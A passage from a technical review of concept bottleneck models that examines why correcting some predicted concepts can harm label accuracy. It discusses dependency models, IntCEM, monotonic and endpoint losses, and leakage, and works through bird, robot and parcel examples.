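An update can even make a concept vector less plausible while improving the label prediction. Correcting only the shaded cardinal's crown gives (0.1, 1), close to the tanager's vector. If the photograph is too dark to tell the two species apart, a well-calibrated realignment network should set the wing to 0.5. No bird in the task has that wing value, so the distance to the nearest training vector rises from 0.1 to 0.5. But with the linear label predictor from the wing-and-crown control experiment, the loss falls from 1.01 to 0.26, because the vector is now weaker evidence for the wrong bird.

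The share of photographs with every concept right is the closest thing to a plausibility measure in these studies. On the bird data, a vector with every concept right is like those an independently trained *f* was trained on. The energy-based model had the highest share at every level of correction, but its label accuracy after corrections was lower than a plain bottleneck's. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* explains that a few right concepts have a large effect on the label when the label depends on the concepts alone. So consistent concepts don't guarantee a good label when the model also predicts the label directly from the photograph.

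Correcting concepts can also reduce accuracy even when the model updates related concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the models on small photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 892 concepts that an image-and-text model had labelled automatically. The autoregressive model's accuracy dipped as they corrected concepts, although it models dependencies between them. They think its independently trained label predictor didn't match what the encoder produced from such noisy labels.

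A direct test would score the plausibility of each vector before the edit, after the edit and after the update. The score should be based on the vectors that *f* was trained on, not on the dependency model. The update sets the remaining concepts to their most likely values under the dependency model, so that model will naturally assign the result a high probability.

Even if the vectors became more plausible, the label might have improved only because more of the concepts were correct. To separate these effects, an experimenter could set a red-winged bird's uncorrected concepts to the values for a different red-winged species. The vector would then resemble those *f* was trained on without being more accurate. If the edit stopped doing harm, the unfamiliar combination of concepts probably caused the harm.

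### When the update overwrites a true value

A dependency model fills in typical values, which is a mistake for an atypical bird. Suppose again that half the birds have a yellow body, half have a yellow crown, and 95% have both or neither. For a bird with a yellow body but no yellow crown, the encoder correctly gives "yellow crown" a low probability, 0.1, but misses the yellow body. If the evidence about the two parts is otherwise independent, correcting the body multiplies the odds of a yellow crown by 19, from 1:9 to 19:9. The probability rises to 0.68, so the crown prediction, which was right before the correction, is now wrong.

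In this example, the update reverses any "no" about the crown that the encoder predicts with less than 95% confidence. This is the best policy on average, since 19 out of 20 yellow-bodied birds have a yellow crown. For the twentieth bird, the person's correct answer may lead the model to make a new mistake.

Most such mistakes don't show up in the bird data, because the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same description. A dependency model can do very well by finding which of the 200 species fits the corrections and filling in that species' vector.

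Synthetic images can provide the missing cases. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) created *SUB*, a benchmark of 38,400 generated images based on 33 of the bird species. Each image replaces one attribute, such as the wing colour or the belly pattern, with one that the species doesn't normally have. Concept bottleneck models struggled to identify the right concepts in these images. A dependency model could make this harder, because when someone corrects several of the bird's typical features, the model will push the altered one back towards its usual value. Such images would therefore be a good test of how often an update overwrites a correct value.

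There is already some evidence that a poor dependency model lowers accuracy. Raman and colleagues replaced each uncorrected concept with the average of the most similar corrected ones. For example, the values for the wing and body might determine the value for the tail. When they measured similarity by how often concepts occur together in the training labels, accuracy on the birds improved, as long as people had corrected between 20% and 80% of the groups. When they changed only the assumed relationships, by taking the similarities from a trained model's internal vectors, accuracy fell by up to 10% even though the corrections were still right.

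Marcou and colleagues saw a milder effect on the animal photographs. After the first corrections, the concept scores became slightly worse at separating images that have a concept from those that don't, then recovered after more corrections. This happened with their own model and, on the complete concept set, with the original stochastic model. Wrong updates could be the cause, but so could the percentiles they inserted for the corrected values, since a percentile can be less extreme than the prediction it replaces.

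### An energy-based model that got worse

Skirzyński and colleagues tested several concept models on computer-generated robots of two types, the Glorps and the Drents. Since they wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, they could give the models exactly the seven concepts that the rule uses. They then corrected the most uncertain concepts with the true values:

| Model | No correction | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
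|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Energy-based model | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |

One correct edit made the plain bottleneck much better and the energy-based model slightly worse. The latter's 2.3-point drop is fairly uncertain, since the two figures have standard errors of 1.2 and 1.4 points over ten training runs.

The harm appears partway through and is gone by the end, as would happen if unfamiliar combinations caused it. But this explanation is less convincing for robots than for birds. The 7,680 possible robots include every combination of body parts, so a correction can't describe an impossible robot, only one that is rare or missing in the training sample.

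It is at least as likely that intervening changes how the model predicts the label. Before any correction, the energy-based model predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image. After an intervention, the label has to depend more on the concepts, and whatever else the encoding contained may be lost. If so, even an edit that changes nothing should make the label prediction worse.

Skirzyński and colleagues ran this control by entering each model's own yes/no answers as if they were corrections. With the seven true concepts, every model did better when given true values than when given its own answers. True values lowered the energy-based model's accuracy by an average of 0.2 points, so its own answers probably lowered it too, even though they left every concept as it was.

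The same control gave a clearer result for concepts that other AI models had chosen or labelled. With these concepts, a single true correction lowered the energy-based model from around 84% to between 66% and 71%, and entering the model's own answers caused a similar drop. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models depended on leakage, which any intervention removes. The smaller drop with the true concepts may have the same cause, and updating the other concepts wouldn't repair it.

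### Separating the edit from the update

If the label improves after a person edits one concept and the dependency model updates the others, the update alone may have caused the improvement. Suppose *f* ignores "yellow body" and relies on "yellow crown". When a person corrects "yellow body", the dependency model switches on "yellow crown", and the label improves. Someone who records only the final label would conclude that *f* uses the body concept as its name suggests.

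A realignment network makes this worry more serious. With enough corrected groups, it could identify the species and output that species' whole vector, so *f* would do little more than read it. The result would then be better evidence about the realignment network than about any concept in the original model.

The remedy is to apply the edit and the update separately as well as together. In an example with the linear predictor from the control experiments, the encoder has mistaken a cardinal for a crow. A person corrects the wing concept, and the dependency model then switches on the crown concept.

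| Applied to the vector | Wing, crown | Loss on the cardinal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 4.14 |
| Edit only | (1, 0) | 4.51 |
| Update only | (0, 1) | 1.32 |
| Edit and update | (1, 1) | 0.04 |

The update alone accounts for 2.82 of the total improvement of 4.10. The wing edit raises the loss without the update but lowers it by 1.28 after the update. This 1.28 reduction is the evidence that *f* uses the wing concept, because it would be zero if *f* did not depend on the wing, however good the final label was.

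This comparison automates the step of correcting the related concepts first. It saves the person from checking the crown, but the crown value is now a guess. If the wing edit still fails after the update, the experimenter should check the crown by hand before drawing conclusions about the wing.

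## Training the label predictor on partly corrected vectors

Group-wise corrections and dependency models change the edited vector before the label predictor *f* receives it. The alternative is to leave the vector partly corrected and train *f* on many similar vectors so that it becomes familiar. This training clearly reduces the harm from partial corrections, but it is less clear that familiarity is the reason. Training a model to respond well to corrections also makes the correction test weaker evidence about the model's concepts.

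In the wing-colour example, predictors P, Q and R differ only in a number *t* that the training data do not determine. Suppose we add to the training data some red-winged birds that the encoder mistook for black-winged ones, with red switched on and black still on. Their vector is (1, 1, 0), and because the birds have red wings, the score should be 2. That requires *t* = 2, which gives an intercept of −2 and weights of 4, 0 and 1. This one new kind of training vector determines the response to the edit, and real red, black and brown wings still score 2, −2 and −1.

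### Random corrections and IntCEM

The simplest way to make partly corrected vectors is to overwrite concepts at random during training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this in their concept embedding models with a method called RandInt, which gives each concept a 25% chance of correction. Models trained with RandInt responded clearly better to corrections than models trained without it.

In ordinary bottlenecks, the same procedure helped slightly on the birds but hurt on celebrity faces, where six concepts have to separate 256 classes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare the procedure to dropout, which randomly deletes a network's inputs so that the network relies less on each one. With an incomplete concept set, *f* may learn to depend less on a concept that training keeps overwriting, whereas a person making corrections needs *f* to depend on that concept more.

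Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, saw two weaknesses in RandInt. It penalises a wrong label equally after one correction or many, and it gives every concept the same chance of correction. Their intervention-aware concept embedding model, IntCEM, instead goes through a sequence of corrections for each training photograph:

1. It corrects a random starting set, which includes each group of concepts with a probability of 25%.
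2. A small network, the policy, picks between one and six further groups, one after another, and the model receives their true values.
3. *f* predicts the label twice, from the starting set and after the last correction.

If *ℓ*₀ is the label loss at the start and *ℓ_T* the loss after *T* further corrections, the objective is

$$\mathcal L = \frac{\ell_0 + \gamma^{T}\ell_T}{1+\gamma^{T}} + \lambda_{\text{roll}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{roll}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}$$

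The last term is the ordinary concept loss. The middle term trains the policy to pick the correction that would most raise the probability of the right label, which can be computed during training because the correct answers are available. With *γ* = 1.1 and six corrections, the loss at the end gets 64% of the weight in the first term. This weighting doesn't seem to matter much, since results hardly changed for values of *γ* from 0.5 to 2, even though values below 1 give the later loss less weight than the earlier one.

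Before any correction, IntCEM was slightly less accurate on the birds than a concept embedding model trained with RandInt (78.0% against 79.0%). After corrections to randomly chosen groups, it was well ahead:

| Groups corrected | Concept embedding model | IntCEM | IntCEM trained without the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 89.7% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| 100% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

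The last column comes from a version trained on random sequences of corrections. On the birds, then, training with the policy added almost nothing to the model's ability to use corrections, but the policy was good at choosing them. When it picked the groups at test time, accuracy with a quarter of them corrected rose to 94.1%. On celebrity faces, training with the policy did help. With a quarter of the concepts corrected at random, accuracy was 42.3% for the model trained with the policy and 33.5% for the one trained without it, about the same as the concept embedding model's 33.3%.

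Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also added the IntCEM losses to ordinary bottlenecks with 22 bird concepts. When the concept values lay between 0 and 1, corrections worked no better than before, and sometimes worse. When they were unbounded scores, accuracy improved after many corrections but varied a lot between training runs. These results count against the idea that unfamiliar vectors are the main obstacle, since *f* receives only the concept values in an ordinary bottleneck. But the results could have other causes. Inserting a constant blocks the gradient, the signal that would otherwise pass from *f* back to the encoder, and 22 single numbers may carry too little information about the species.

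### The endpoint loss and the monotonic loss

IntCEM rewards a good prediction at the end of a sequence, but a correction along the way can still make things worse. Verghese and colleagues designed a loss for that problem. If *R_S* is the average label loss after someone corrects the concepts in *S*, their harm measure is *η*(*S*) = *R_S* − *R*_∅. No set of corrections can be harmful if one more correction never raises the loss:

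$$R_{S\cup\{i\}} \le R_S \quad \text{for every set } S \text{ and every concept } i \text{ outside it}$$

Espinosa Zarlenga recommends an endpoint loss, which penalizes errors after a full correction. It added only about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model. As the weight on this loss grows, *f* is trained more like it would be in independent training, which does not constrain its predictions on partly corrected vectors.

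The monotonic loss compares the loss on one photograph before and after a single additional correction, and penalises increases only:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb E_{(S,i)}\,\mathbb E_{(x,c,y)}\big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\big]$$

It is stricter than the harm measure, in which a gain on one bird can offset a loss on another.

For the red-winged bird whose wing the encoder predicted as black, the score starts at −2 and ends at 2. After one correction, it is *t* if the person switches red on first and −*t* if they switch black off first. Neither order lowers the score at any step as long as *t* lies between −2 and 2. The monotonic loss therefore excludes Q (*t* = 3) and R (*t* = −3) but allows P. It only requires the score for a two-coloured wing to lie between the starting and final scores.

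Both losses are necessary. Training can lower the monotonic loss either by improving the later prediction or by worsening the earlier one. The ordinary label loss discourages the latter at the start of the sequence, and the endpoint loss keeps the prediction good at the end. A predictor that ignores the named concepts has a monotonic loss of zero, because corrections don't change its predictions.

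With *k* concepts there are *k* × 2^(*k*−1) possible steps, or 80 for five concepts and about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ for fifty. Verghese and colleagues sample five steps for each batch of training examples. They choose the number of concepts already corrected uniformly from 0 to *k* − 1, shuffle the concepts, take that many from the front as the corrected set *S*, and correct the next one. Every stage of the sequence is therefore equally likely to be sampled, so with fifty concepts only 6% of the sampled steps are among the first three corrections, the ones a busy user is most likely to make.

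The monotonic loss treats the predicted concepts as constants, so its gradient reaches *f* and the residual but not the concept encoder. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by altering the concept predictions, for instance by making them worse so that correcting them looks more useful. In the synthetic experiments, concept error rose noticeably when Verghese and colleagues let the gradient reach the concept encoder.

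### The synthetic and bird experiments

In the synthetic task, the annotated and unannotated concepts are continuous and normally distributed. The model receives 64 noisy mixtures of them and predicts a yes/no label. The concept encoder, the residual and *f* are all linear. Verghese and colleagues tested all 32 sets of corrections to the five annotated concepts, and all 120 orders of correcting them, on 10,500 models with different settings.

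Without either loss, 84% of the orders were harmful at some point, and a full correction was harmful on average. The endpoint loss made the full correction helpful, but some partial corrections were still harmful. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest harm from a partial correction by up to 99.7%. On its own, the monotonic loss reduced the harm of a full correction less than the endpoint loss did. With moderate weights on the two losses, label accuracy changed by at most 0.043 percentage points.

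For the birds, Verghese and colleagues used the crowdworkers' marks on individual photographs, not the species-level values, and drew their 80 concept sets from all 312 attributes. These sets are far from complete. Even the best of them left a linear classifier with about 60% of its initial uncertainty about the species. A frozen image network supplied the features, and the residual had 32 entries. They trained three models on each set from the same starting weights and tested all three on the same 512 random orders. The model with ordinary training had an accuracy of 77.9% before correction and a mean squared concept error of 0.141. The other two compare as follows:

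| Training | Orders with a harmful state | Largest partial harm | Accuracy before correction | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint loss | 91.2% | 0.0054 | 78.2% | 0.156 |
| Endpoint and monotonic losses | 51.4% | 0.0004 | 78.1% | 0.146 |

The largest partial harm fell by 92.6%. The remaining 51.4% overstates the problem, because even a tiny rise in the average loss counts as harm.

The benefit of corrections is also tiny. After endpoint training, a full correction probably lowered the average loss by only about a quarter of 1%. The bird experiment is good evidence that training can remove small harms, but it would be more convincing on a model that gains enough from corrections to make them worthwhile.

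Perhaps surprisingly, the monotonic loss works on the birds even though each model trained on at most 22,500 sampled steps out of 2.8 × 10¹⁶. The linear *f* probably helps, because correcting a given concept value then changes the species scores by the same amount whatever the other concepts are, so what the model learns from one step carries over to many others. A non-linear predictor might need far more samples.

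The endpoint loss also made the concept predictions about 10% worse. It can't affect the concept encoder directly, since a full correction replaces all the predictions. It probably acts through the ordinary label loss, which may move the predictions further from their annotations once *f* gives them more weight.

### Whether familiarity explains the improvement

Verghese and colleagues suggest that the monotonic loss helps because it exposes *f* to many mixtures of right and wrong concept values. Without plausibility scores, this remains a hypothesis. The drop in harm doesn't test it, because a loss that penalises harm directly should reduce harm whatever causes it.

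Correlations between concepts can't fully explain the harm, because the synthetic findings held for three patterns of dependence, including one in which all the concepts were independent. When concepts are independent, no value of one makes any value of another less likely. At least two other mechanisms could cause harm in that case.

The first involves the residual. Suppose one model computes its score as 3*ĉ* + *r*, where *ĉ* is a predicted concept and *r* is the residual. A second model gives the concept a weight of −1 and uses *r* + 4*ĉ* as its residual, which it can compute because the residual comes from the same image. The two models agree on every uncorrected image, so ordinary training can't distinguish them. But correcting *ĉ* from 0.2 to 1 raises the first score by 2.4 and lowers the second by 0.8. The corrected concept vector may be ordinary, and only its pairing with the residual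 is new. Endpoint training penalizes the second model because its residual still contains four times the encoder's mistake after the correction.

Concept errors that cancel each other can make a partial correction harmful even without a residual. Suppose a photograph shows two parcels on a scale that reads 10 kg, where the concepts are the two weights and the label is their total. The photograph doesn't show how the weight is divided, so the encoder predicts 5 and 5, and *f* correctly adds them to 10. If someone weighs the first parcel and corrects its value to 7, the output becomes 12, and correcting the second to 3 brings it back to 10. The concepts are independent and complete, *f* is exactly right, and 7 and 5 are plausible weights, yet the harm appears after the first correction and disappears after the second, just as it would with an unseen combination. The synthetic inputs also mix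 the concepts, so cancelling errors could cause some of the harm from partial correction there.

Retraining a strict bottleneck on such vectors can't fully solve the parcel problem, because (7, 5) is also the correct description of two parcels that weigh 12 kg. With a residual that passes on the scale's reading, *f* could be right every time without using the corrections. Updating the second weight to 3 after the first correction would be a better repair.

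Leakage can produce a similar dip. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that the accuracy of jointly trained bottlenecks fell in the middle of a series of group corrections, and attributes the drop to leaky concepts. A penalty on the information that the concepts carry about the image cut one leakage score from 4.7 to 2.0, and accuracy then rose steadily as groups were corrected. This fits the leakage explanation, although the penalty may also have changed how *f* responds to unfamiliar vectors.

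A fairer test of whether familiarity matters would be to train one copy of *f* on plausible partly corrected vectors and another on implausible ones, using the ordinary label loss and equal numbers of corrected concepts. If familiarity matters, predictions after implausible edits should improve mainly in the second copy.

### The cost of impossible vectors

Verghese and colleagues sample concepts one at a time during training too, so *f* can learn from vectors with two wing colours or none. If training applies the ordinary label loss to such a vector, as RandInt does, the vector takes the label of its source photograph, and photographs with different labels can produce the same vector. A red-winged bird that the encoder classified as black gives (1, 1, 0) when someone switches red on, and its target score is 2. A black-winged bird that the encoder classified as red gives the same vector when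 someone switches black on, but its target score is −2. If the first mistake is three times as common as the second, training with squared error gives the vector a score of 1.

That score reflects how the encoder tends to predict concepts, not anything about wings. It will be wrong for an encoder with different tendencies and for users who correct concepts in another order.

A half-corrected vector can also match that of a real species. If the encoder mistakes a cardinal for a crow and someone corrects only its crown, the cardinal gets the tanager's vector, (0, 1). Suppose cardinals and tanagers are equally common in training, and one cardinal in five has this half-corrected vector. A well-calibrated *f* then gives real tanagers a one in six chance of being cardinals. This is sensible if users leave that many cardinals half-corrected, but otherwise it only makes *f* less certain about tanagers.

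If we correct a random half of the concepts during training, a group of four has only a one in eight chance of being wholly corrected or wholly untouched. Users who answer one question per group correct all of it or none of it, so much of the training may go into vectors that no user creates. In that case it makes more sense to sample whole groups, as IntCEM does.

### What the trained model says about its concepts

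A good response to corrections is weaker evidence of faithfulness when training has rewarded that response, but it still shows that *f* uses the inserted values. There is further evidence of this for IntCEM, whose accuracy dropped sharply after a handful of deliberately wrong corrections, whereas concept embedding models tolerate a few. This sensitivity is a drawback when users make mistakes.

These results don't show that the encoder's own values represent the concepts they are named after. Espinosa Zarlenga's image classifier learned to respond to corrections without being trained to predict the concepts. IntCEM is trained to predict them, but its representations can still be less pure than those of other models. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* measured a leakage score of 8.7 for IntCEM on the birds, compared with 3.8 to 4.7 for five other designs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues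 suggest that the leakage may help IntCEM use corrections, because swapping one concept vector for another leaves the extra information in place. But the information penalty lowered IntCEM's leakage score to about 6.1 while improving its accuracy and its response to corrections, so at least some of the leakage was unnecessary.

When the question is about an existing model, it is safer to keep *f* fixed. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* also trains on simulated corrections, averaging the loss over several random sets of a fixed size for each photograph, but it trains only the module that updates the other concepts. Any improvement must come from better concept values, since *f* is unchanged. If *f* were retrained on the corrections, its success would not explain why the correction failed in the old model.
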